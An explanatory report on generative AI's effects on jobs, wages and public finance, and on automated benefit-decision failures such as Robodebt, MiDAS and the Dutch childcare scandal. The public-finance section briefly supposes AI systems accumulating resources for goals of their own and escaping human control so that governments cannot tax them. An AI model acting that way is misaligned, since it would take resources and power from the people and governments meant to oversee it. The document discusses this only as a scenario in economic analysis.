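A null result, meaning a study that detects no clear effect, may reflect either a small effect or imprecise data. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, tried to tell these apart for the United States. Their main calculation has five steps:

1. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours. They said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or a little over a third of an hour for each hour of use.
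2. Suppose employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, which Meng and Chen call full conversion. Employment would then fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time that involved AI.
3. Workers in exposed occupations use AI more, so full conversion would reduce employment there relative to other occupations. Meng and Chen's figures imply a relative fall of about 4.6% by early 2026.
4. In the main national household survey, employment in exposed occupations had actually risen by about 1% relative to the others since early 2022. But the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5% to a rise of nearly 8%.
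5. A fall of 4.6% is within that range, so the survey cannot rule out full conversion.

Meng and Chen express the comparison per unit of AI time. Their data narrowly fail to rule out full conversion, which would produce a response of 0.36, because they allow a response of up to 0.39. One version of an earlier calculation did rule it out, but that result disappeared when they increased the number of random simulations from 499 to almost two million. They also assume that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. If it rose just over 10% more steeply, the main comparison would rule out full conversion. The margin is wider in a second comparison, where the upper limit is 0.45 and the benchmark is 0.35. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made several of these choices after seeing the results.

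The central estimate is a small rise, so these results are not evidence that employers turned the saved time into job cuts. But AI did so little of most people's work that a national survey could have missed the cuts even if employers had converted all the time saved. Workers saved at most about 2% of their hours, so full conversion would have eliminated roughly 2% of jobs nationally, about as many as a mild recession. Governments have dealt with losses of that size before. However, a null result from a period when AI assisted with 5% of working hours is little guide to a period when it does half the work.

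Danish records are more precise, but they don't rule out job losses either. Meng and Chen separately calculate that Humlum and Vestergaard could have missed job losses among young workers equivalent to about a third of the time that chatbots saved, assuming that all the losses fell on the young.

### Britain's long wait for higher wages

Even if employment stays stable, workers may not share in the gains from a new technology. In "Engels' pause" (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. Much of the difference went to the owners of capital as profit. Real wages then caught up, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%, but someone who entered a cotton mill as a child in 1800 might not have lived to benefit.

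Allen argues that the new machines and towns required heavy investment, which had to come out of profits, and that wages rose once enough capital had accumulated. Estimates of the pause's length depend on which price and wage records historians trust. Gregory Clark's figures, for example, show wages rising faster in the early nineteenth century.

At first the law mostly helped employers. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800, rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, and made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812. It legalised unions in 1824 but restricted them again a year later. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed a few inspectors to enforce the rule. An act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Unions gained firmer legal protection in 1871, after many urban working men had won the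 vote. In 1911 Parliament introduced compulsory unemployment insurance for a few trades.

Wages were already recovering before most of these laws took effect, so the laws did not end the pause by themselves. They did make work safer, shorten working hours and give workers more say over their share of the gains. Under the definitions used here, factory labour was at least partly a new problem in 1800, because factory inspectors and unemployment insurance did not yet exist. The same harms would count as amplified today, because most rich countries have these institutions and could expand them.

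### From exposed jobs to all cognitive work

The evidence on today's models is consistent with AI amplifying existing governance problems. Meng and Chen report that young workers in AI-exposed occupations suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. If AI is now adding to the problem, governments can try existing remedies such as hiring subsidies, apprenticeships and retraining. Unemployment insurance often excludes graduates who have never had a job, but legislatures can change who qualifies.

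A shortage of experienced staff may be harder to repair. A firm that hires no juniors today saves money and can recruit staff trained elsewhere in ten years, unless every other firm has done the same. Governments have already faced this problem with apprenticeships, and some make all employers pay a training levy. A levy works as long as there are still experienced people to teach.

Most of these studies compare occupations exposed to AI with occupations it affects less. Fully general AI would undermine that comparison. If it could do essentially all cognitive work, only physical work and jobs in which customers want a human being would be left for comparison. New tasks would also protect workers less. The Danish chatbot users who took on new work were checking output and writing rules, which are cognitive tasks that general AI could also do. Britain's example has a similar limit, since its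 unions relied on strikes, which work only while employers need the workers.

Payroll records could still give early warning that AI is starting to affect jobs in a new way. The gap is now mostly limited to young people and to occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI. If it spread to experienced workers, and the firms that adopted AI stopped creating new tasks for people, retraining would start to lose its purpose.

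## What economic models say would change if AI could do all work

Automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. Suppose the imaginary benefit office has ten caseworkers who each work 40 hours a week, and every claim takes one hour of reading and one hour of judgment. They decide 200 claims a week. If software does the reading, they can decide 400, but the office must hire more people who can judge claims to decide more than that. If software can judge claims too, the office can expand by buying computing power instead. Economists expect a break between partial and full automation because better machines no longer raise the demand for workers once software can do the whole job.

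In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what this would mean for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do every economically valuable task with some finite amount of compute, and that the world's compute keeps growing without limit. These tasks include physical work, since software can control machines, and work that depends on human warmth, because he supposes that a tireless AI therapist with enough compute could make up for not being a person. AGI in his sense makes full automation possible, but some tasks may need so much compute that automating them isn't worthwhile and people keep doing them.

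### From a product to a sum

Restrepo calls a kind of work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too or its price rises without limit. Other work is "supplementary". Producing energy, moving goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. He suggests that the arts, hospitality and the work of judges may be supplementary, since the economy could keep growing without more of them. This claim is only about growth, and people waiting years for a court hearing could still benefit from more work by judges.

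His first result is that the economy eventually uses compute for all bottleneck work. In his model, the number of people is nearly fixed while compute keeps growing. If only people did some bottleneck task, they would hold back everything else, and it would soon be worth using compute for that task as well. This would happen even if people specialised in whatever they do least badly, which seems to contradict the theory of comparative advantage. That theory holds that two countries can both gain by specialising and trading even if one is better at everything.

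Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, it combines with labour in a different way. Economists often model output as a product of the two, so that more compute makes each worker more productive. In Restrepo's model, output eventually becomes a sum:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's total compute. H is "human compute", the compute needed to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Supplementary work that only people do adds a limited amount of output.

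Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace each of the ten caseworkers, so H is 1,000. If Q is also 1,000, the caseworkers produce half the output. If Q rises to 99,000, they produce as much as before, but that is now 1% of the total. In both cases each caseworker earns 100 × A, the value of the compute she saves. Her wage stays above zero because replacing her would use compute that could do something else, but it does not grow with the economy. People in supplementary jobs that firms leave to humans earn less than the cost of automating their work, since firms would otherwise automate it.

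The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, therefore cannot exceed this limit:

H ÷ (Q + H)

It tends to zero as Q grows.

Workers could receive a much smaller share of total income and still earn more money, if the total grew enough. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy without AI. He imagines moving a small, representative part of the workforce to a zone that bans AI, where they produce what they produced before AI. If their market wages were lower than the value of that output, the move would raise total output, so a competitive economy would already have made it. The proof covers workers' total earnings, so an accountant could lose while a nurse gained. It also assumes that production in the zone needs only people. If it needed land or energy, the zone would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo answers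 that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise, but workers who own no land could still be worse off.

During the transition to this economy, wages could change gradually or suddenly, depending on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when they can spare enough compute for it, and wages change gradually. If better algorithms are the obstacle, one breakthrough can replace a skill very quickly. Workers whose remaining task can't yet be automated would earn a large premium, then lose it all at once. Both obstacles exist today. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, but there are also many tasks that today's models cannot do with any amount of compute.

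In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, and output then grows faster than compute. Restrepo still finds no runaway growth, because he takes the growth of compute as given. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of a self-sustaining loop at about even, but that loop would need AI to speed up its own improvement, which Restrepo's model leaves out.

### How much compute would match the workforce

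Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. At 10^16, human compute for the world's 8 billion people is 8 × 10^25 operations a second. If total compute were 10^21, the figure he gives for the present, the formula's upper limit on workers' share of income would be almost 100%. The limit falls to 50% when total compute equals human compute, and to about 7% when total compute is 10^27.

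Restrepo's figure for current computing capacity rests on a 2023 estimate and is far out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so all the chips sold could perform about 4 × 10^22. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to about 10^23. That is a hundred times Restrepo's figure, but the limit on the labour share would still be 99.9%.

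If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year from there, the limit would fall on these dates:

| Operations a second per brain | Human compute | Limit reaches 50% | Limit reaches 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10^16 | 8 × 10^25 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 10^18 | 8 × 10^27 | 2038 | 2041 |

Estimates of the brain's compute differ by a factor of a thousand, but AI compute is growing so fast that this moves the dates by only about seven years. Errors in the chip count matter even less, because most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a range of about twofold, and compute grows by that much in less than a year.

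These dates are not forecasts of the labour share, because the limit applies only if AI can do all work by then and the model ignores income from land and buildings. The growth also may not last. Epoch AI notes that the largest buyers have raised their spending on data centres by about 70% a year, and that total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. It expects compute growth at the leading companies to slow unless AI transforms the economy.

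Brain operations may also be the wrong measure, since the limit depends on how much compute software needs to do a worker's most demanding task. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* found that a count based on 10^15 operations per brain gave about 500 times fewer AI workers than its own method. If software could replace a worker at every task with 500 times less compute than the brain-based figure, human compute would be only about 1.6 × 10^22 and the limit would already be about 14%. AI can't yet replace workers at every task, but the efficiency of future software could move the dates by more than the disagreement over brain operations does.

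### Objections to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could replace people in every job. In *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo's paper, they give the example of sports fans, who want to watch human beings struggle and win. But they show that output could grow without limit even if AI did only some tasks, as long as those tasks were enough to sustain growth. Athletes could then keep their jobs while labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

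Another of their objections threatens the result itself. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling compute and labour doubles output. A shortage of rare earth minerals or other materials could prevent that. So could people's tastes, since households spend a growing part of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. If they insisted on human teachers and nurses, wages could rise along with the economy and the labour share might settle well above zero. Restrepo answers that hardly anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor for the sake of the human touch, an argument that is more persuasive for diagnosis than for teaching young children.

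Thompson and colleagues are also less sure that workers would gain. Restrepo's proof compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's workers would start from an economy that is already partly automated. Earlier research by Thompson and the economist David Autor found that wages tend to fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

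Their last objection is that compute may stay too expensive. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. They cite a computer vision study which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But Stewart (2026) has since reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. The objection is now stronger for tasks that need cameras and machinery than for work on a screen.

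Acemoglu, Restrepo's long-standing co-author, expects much less from AI over the next decade. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplies the share of tasks that AI will take over or assist by the average cost saving per task. He estimates that firms will find AI worth using for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and that it will cut labour costs in those tasks by about 27%. Because labour is only part of the cost of a task, he concludes that productivity will rise by no more than 0.66% in total over the decade.

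This is a sensible way to value a tool that makes some tasks cheaper, but it could not reveal a sudden change that happens only once AI can do the remaining tasks too. His estimates of cost savings also come from early experiments with chatbots. The two economists therefore disagree more about how much of the economy's work AI will do than about how an economy works. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that Acemoglu accepts he could be wrong, and thinks it useful to ask how governments would raise money if the labour share did collapse.

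### Taxing wages, then spending, then machines

Rich countries rely mainly on taxes on wages and, to a lesser extent, on taxes on spending. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect AI that can do virtually all mental and physical work to erode these two sources one after the other.

In their first stage, people still consume most of what the economy produces but earn little of it by working. Raising the tax on wages would not make up the loss, because higher rates discourage work. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of output:

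s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the most a wage tax can raise is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and less than 5% when it is 5%. All US taxes together raise about 25% of GDP. With the same ε, no wage tax could raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29%.

A tax on spending would still work at this stage, because people who live on profits also buy things. A constant tax on all consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off levy on existing wealth, and it does not discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a rate of about 37.5% on top of prices could replace every US tax. At rates like that, more people would evade the tax or do things for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher.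 Governments might then need different rates for different goods, which most tax economists now think is not worth the trouble. It would also help to tax rents more heavily. Rents are income beyond what it takes to attract an investment, such as monopoly profits or the value of unimproved land.

In the second stage, most output never reaches human consumers. AI systems might accumulate resources for goals of their own, or a few owners who already have everything they want might reinvest nearly all their profits in more AI. A tax on consumption would miss this income, so governments would have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting this tax to harvesting a growing stock, since whatever people take this year cannot grow for next year.

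In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. The tax applies to the whole stock, not just the year's gains. If a stock of 100 grew to 120 in a year, the tax would take 4.8 and leave 115.2, so with the same growth the next year's revenue would be about 15% larger. Under another standard assumption about how people weigh present against future consumption, the best rate for the same growth is about 11%.

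Whether a proposed "AI tax" makes sense depends on when legislators adopt it. A tax on the AI services that consumers buy resembles value-added tax (VAT) and suits the first stage, when people are still the main consumers. A tax on compute would discourage investment during that stage, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save it for the second.

Weinzierl thinks most of this is closer to current practice than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and most countries tax dividends and corporate profits. He adds that such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may matter more than any investment the taxes discourage. Korinek and Lockwood partly agree, saying that corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that are not people, could be the basis of a harvesting tax. But today's corporate income tax lets companies deduct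 depreciation and interest, so it exempts much of the ordinary return on capital that a harvesting tax would need to reach.

His sharper question about the second stage is why AI systems that had escaped human control would let anyone tax them. No tax design can solve that problem. The harvesting model is useful only if governments can still enforce their laws against the people or AI systems that hold the capital.

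### The American labour share in 2026

The labour share may never fall that far. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calculates that US tax revenue would drop below its starting level only if the labour share fell from 57% to 52% after one year, 47% after two or about 21% after ten. The threshold falls over time because economic growth keeps adding to revenue. ITIF considers such a decline close to implausible. From the 1950s to 2023 the share mostly stayed between 57% and 64%, and workers who lost jobs to machines often moved into new occupations.

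The calculation sets a low standard because it measures only whether revenue falls in dollars, while public salaries and pensions tend to rise with the economy. In ITIF's ten-year case, revenue would end at about the same dollar amount but fall from about 17% of GDP to about 11%. ITIF overstates that loss, though, because it counts no extra tax from the profits that would replace wages. Its argument depends mostly on displaced workers finding new kinds of work, but general AI could do that work too.

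By some measures the American labour share is already at a record low. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), the Commerce Department reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Workers have received at least half of national income in every full year since 1929, but probably won't in 2026. A Bureau of Labor Statistics series fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, compared with 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The series measure labour income differently, so neither figure shows that the country has crossed one of ITIF's thresholds.

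AI is only one possible cause of the long decline in labour's share of GDP. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, attributes it to automation in general, globalisation and weaker unions. ITIF's series had already reached the bottom of its usual range by 2023, when few firms had reorganised their work around language models. The share can also fall because profits surge while wages hold steady, and Crosby reports that corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone. AI may have contributed by raising profits at companies that sell chips and computing power, without replacing many workers. This would fit the payroll studies, which found no economy-wide displacement. At about 50%, the labour share is still far above 29%, the level at which taxes on wages could no longer raise as much as the United States now collects.

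### Which schemes would fail even if perfectly run

Applying the test for a new problem means finding which schemes would still fail if everyone paid what the law required, so it doesn't matter here whether tax offices are short of staff or companies hide their profits.

| Scheme | People still consume most output | AI systems absorb most output |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | Fail, because too little income comes from work | Fail |
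| Unemployment insurance paid for by workers and employers | Fails, because few people contribute and most need help | Fails |
| VAT | Works at higher rates | Fails, because most output escapes it |
| Corporate income tax | Works, though deductions exempt much of the return | Works if governments redesign it |
| Taxes on land and other rents | Work, and become more valuable | Work where governments can identify the rents |

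Unemployment insurance is the clearest example of a system that would fail if most people lost their work for good. It collects contributions from workers and supports people between jobs. In a recession the fund may run short, but most people keep their jobs and most of the others eventually find new ones, so the government can lend the fund money and recover it later. If most job losses were permanent, almost nobody would contribute, and the unemployed would have no next job to go to. Higher contribution rates and honest administrators would not help. Contributory pensions would have a similar problem, because people who had never held a job would have no record of contributions.

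Insurance schemes built on wages would fail in a new way, but governments could pay for benefits with other taxes they already have. A legislature could raise VAT, tighten corporate income tax and pay everyone an income whether or not they had ever worked. As long as people consumed most of what the economy produced, the shortage of revenue would be an amplified problem rather than a new one. It would become partly new if AI systems used most of the output, because corporate income tax would then have to cover ordinary returns, which its present rules largely exempt.

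A country whose residents own little AI would reach the limits of its tax system sooner. The households paying its VAT would have lost their wages and received few of the profits, and it could not easily tax companies whose owners and data centres were abroad. Poor countries face a version of this problem now, but most of their people can still earn money by working.

The economists disagree about how to spend the money. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives the same sum, because people can then decide for themselves whether to work. Weinzierl suspects that a large, permanent basic income would not be enough to help societies adjust, and suggests subsidising work that gives people purpose even if the market pays little for it. Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model, so a government could top them up. But if the subsidy supplied nearly all of a worker's income, it would differ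 from a basic income mainly because she would have to go to work to get it.

Restrepo also suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Korinek and Lockwood propose a gentler version, a public investment fund that buys shares in AI companies. The fund would earn ordinary returns if AI had less effect than expected and far more if it transformed the economy, so it would pay most when wage taxes were falling short. Governments can start such a fund with existing powers, as several have done with oil revenue. Like Davidson's investment scheme, it would be easiest to build up early, while wage taxes still raise enough to buy the shares.

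## What automated decisions have done in public services

Governments automated benefit decisions long before software could write a letter or read a medical report. Inquiries, auditors and courts have documented three failures unusually fully: Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. All three involved narrow systems, and Robodebt used a simple formula with no AI, so these cases offer little evidence of what general AI can do. They are still good evidence of how governments behave when software makes the same mistake thousands of times.

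### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In July 2015 the Department of Human Services began checking past payments against tax records, which showed earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the department divided a year's earnings equally among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference and demanded money back if they could not.

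Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no earnings in the 13 fortnights without work, but the formula counts A$1,000 of undeclared earnings in each. If the full benefit were A$500 and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she would be entitled to only A$50 under the formula, and the other A$450 would count as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights, her debt would come to A$5,850, although she owed nothing. The formula also underestimates her pay in the fortnights she worked, but this does not reduce the debt because she claimed no benefits then.

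Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay, and many people who need benefits have irregular work. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially likely to be wrong for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

The scheme also made recipients prove that they owed nothing. Some had to find payslips from several years earlier, since the department went back as far as 2010. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Automated letters let the department pursue far more people. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000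 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, but the court counted only people whose debts relied on averaging.

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method for assessing income would not change. The scheme was the main part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

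The ordinary checks then failed to stop the scheme. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither changed its practice nor appealed, so no higher court settled the question and other people's debts stood. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had deliberately misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It referred neither official for prosecution, because key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. The scheme ended in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was unlawful and the government conceded a test case.

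### The same mistake in Michigan

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had already made much the same mistake. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and set penalties, which could reach tens of thousands of dollars. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports a total of roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people.

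The often-quoted figure that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time comes from a review of more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) explains. Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of those and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The error rate was therefore much lower when staff were involved, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and staff still helped to accuse thousands of people wrongly.

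One reason is that the staff and the computer followed the same bad rule. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have been earning while she claimed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. A person who checks a computer's decision will not correct it if she has been told to make the same mistake. The $47 million system also had a problem importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

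People accused of fraud could appeal, but many did not know what they had to answer. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that auditors told the agency to explain its accusations better. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the agency's notices in 2014 were so poor that people could not appeal in time. Only 8% of the accusations that people did appeal were upheld.

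### Small errors and ruinous debts in the Netherlands

The Dutch scandal involved a system that learned from data, but the law caused much of the harm. Parents receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare and pay the rest themselves. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), describes an "all or nothing" approach to mistakes. If a parent had not paid all of her own contribution, the tax authority could cancel the allowance for the whole year. For example, a parent who received €10,000 but underpaid her contribution by €200 could have to repay the full €10,000. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused her a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 each in this example. Some parents faced the seizure of their cars or the forced sale of their homes.

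The software helped decide whom officials investigated. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, scored new ones on several dozen indicators, and selected the riskiest for a manual check. The Dutch data protection authority found the model discriminatory because one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that the official who checked a selected application saw the risk score but no reasons for it.

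Officials also acted against whole groups without using the model. When they suspected fraud at a childcare agency, they could stop payments to all its customers before investigating any of them. Under their "80/20" approach, they accepted that they would pursue some law-abiding parents. The tax authority received €25 million for extra checks, but had to recover that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Parliament had passed the law without a hardship clause, which would have allowed exceptions in extreme cases. The government's advisers had recommended one in 2004, but ministers in effect replied that the benefits office had to work like a machine. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

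The inquiry may understate software's role because its terms of reference excluded risk profiles that used nationality. A second inquiry did examine those profiles and still blamed people and institutions. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) concludes that the government, parliament and the courts all failed, and that the causes remain: "It could happen again tomorrow". NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop large-scale data analysis for fraud profiling.

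Ministers had received early warnings. In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry described full repayment as a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules, and victims wrote to the minister later that year. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but until 2019 ministers thought the case was isolated. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who had applied as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

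### How long redress took

Once Australia admitted the mistake, it refunded the money fairly quickly, returning A$708 million of the A$751 million within about a year of the test case. One rule had produced all the unlawful debts, so officials could search for every debt that relied on averaging without having to decide whether each person had been honest.

Compensation for the harm took much longer. The first settlement, in 2021, was for A$112 million. Murphy saw little evidence then that ministers or senior officials had known they were breaking the law, but the Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, and some victims reopened the case. In June 2026 another Federal Court judge approved a further A$475 million. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, explains that most people who had repaid unlawful debts can take A$1,750 without proving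 any loss or apply for a larger sum with evidence. Where the scheme contributed to a person's death, close relatives and partners who suffered psychiatric illness can also claim. The last payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

Michigan's MiDAS computer system stopped deciding fraud cases alone in August 2015. By May 2017 the agency had refunded $722,093 on cases it had reversed, and Bridge Michigan reports a further payout in autumn 2022. The agency's director, Dale (2023), wrote that replacing MiDAS would cost $78 million.

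Dutch officials had treated parents badly in several ways, so the government could not undo its decisions with a single search. Caseworkers had to go through each parent's file year by year and listen to the parent's account. Closer reviews found that about 14,740 parents whom a first check had not recognised as victims were victims. The average award was about €40,400, and every recognised victim receives at least €30,000. Parents and others had filed 19,903 objections by the end of 2025, of which about 8,700 were still open. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, that it had paid more than €1.7 billion in compensation by that date. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges that by July 2026 members of parliament were asking whether some parents had received too much.

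Redress for mistakes by general-purpose AI would probably look more like the Dutch operation than the Australian refunds. An assistant's mistakes follow no single rule, so somebody would have to reopen every case its advice might have affected. An office could make that easier by recording the model version, the documents supplied to it and its recommendation in each case. Investigators could reconstruct the fixed rules of MiDAS and Robodebt years later, but a developer may have withdrawn an old model by the time a claimant complains.

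### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025, *MIT Technology Review*) describes how Amsterdam tried to find out, after the childcare scandal, whether careful design could prevent such harm. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a choice that caseworkers normally made. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. Its designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid postcodes and other details that might stand in for them. They chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, consulted outside experts and tested the results for bias. A council that represents welfare recipients still opposed it.

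The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, even though it did not use their nationality. To correct this, developers gave some past cases more weight in training, and the gap shrank in tests. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the city abandoned it.

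The trial is evidence that a developer cannot remove bias once and then rely on the result. But the safeguards did work in one important respect, because the city had decided in advance to test the model on live cases, looked for bias in both directions, and was willing to stop. Michigan and Australia looked for errors mainly after they had accused people. Abandoning Smart Check did not make caseworkers' own choices fair, so a city that rejects a model for bias has good reason to test its staff in the same way.

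### Chatbots and prescriptions

General-purpose models were first used in public services to give advice. In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help businesses. It told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. Officials also give wrong advice, but a chatbot can give it to anyone at any hour. The person may never learn that the advice was wrong, whereas someone who is refused a benefit gets a letter that they can challenge.

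Many people now ask private chatbots such questions. Public bodies do not directly control these chatbots, which might, for example, give a voter an outdated registration deadline or send her to the wrong polling place.

Even a low error rate would matter in an election, because people cannot vote once it is over. Election offices have dealt with wrong information by publishing correct information and making it easy to find. That still works if chatbots use the official page, and developers could send voters straight to it.

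A government could go further and let AI make medical decisions. Suppose a state allowed an AI system to issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Oversight might become lighter in stages:

1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision after the AI has made it.
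3. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

This would be much more cautious than MiDAS, which decided thousands of cases before anyone checked them systematically. But a few hundred patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous choice for one patient in 500, the chance of seeing no such case would be 82% among the first 100 patients and 37% among the first 500. Acne creams would be a sensible place to start because most mistakes would do little lasting harm. The same three stages would protect patients poorly if the drug could kill someone. A good record is also weaker evidence of how the system will perform after an update, so the state would need to decide when a new version has to go back to the first stage.

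### Accurate systems and bad rules

On one reading of these cases, bad law, pressure to save money and weak appeals were the main causes of failure, and better AI would make such failures larger. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) similarly argues, from research on digital government, that results depend less on the quality of the model than on an agency's routines, data and lines of responsibility, though it offers no new data.

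The Dutch case supports this reading most strongly. Many parents had made real mistakes in their paperwork. A more accurate system would have found more of these mistakes and, under the all-or-nothing rule, ruined more families. Australia's problem was partly factual, and a general-purpose model might have reduced it by reading payslips and asking employers which weeks a person had worked. But the department already had legal advice against averaging, and a government willing to ignore that advice could have instructed a better model to average too.

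The other reading is that more capable systems will correct such errors but leave officials unable to check or explain decisions. There is less evidence for this so far. The Dutch risk score came without reasons, but an official could still compare the application with a parent's invoices. Tribunal members did not need to inspect Robodebt's software to reject its debts, because the department had no evidence of what the person had earned in each fortnight. Michigan's agency could have given reasons in its notices but failed to do so.

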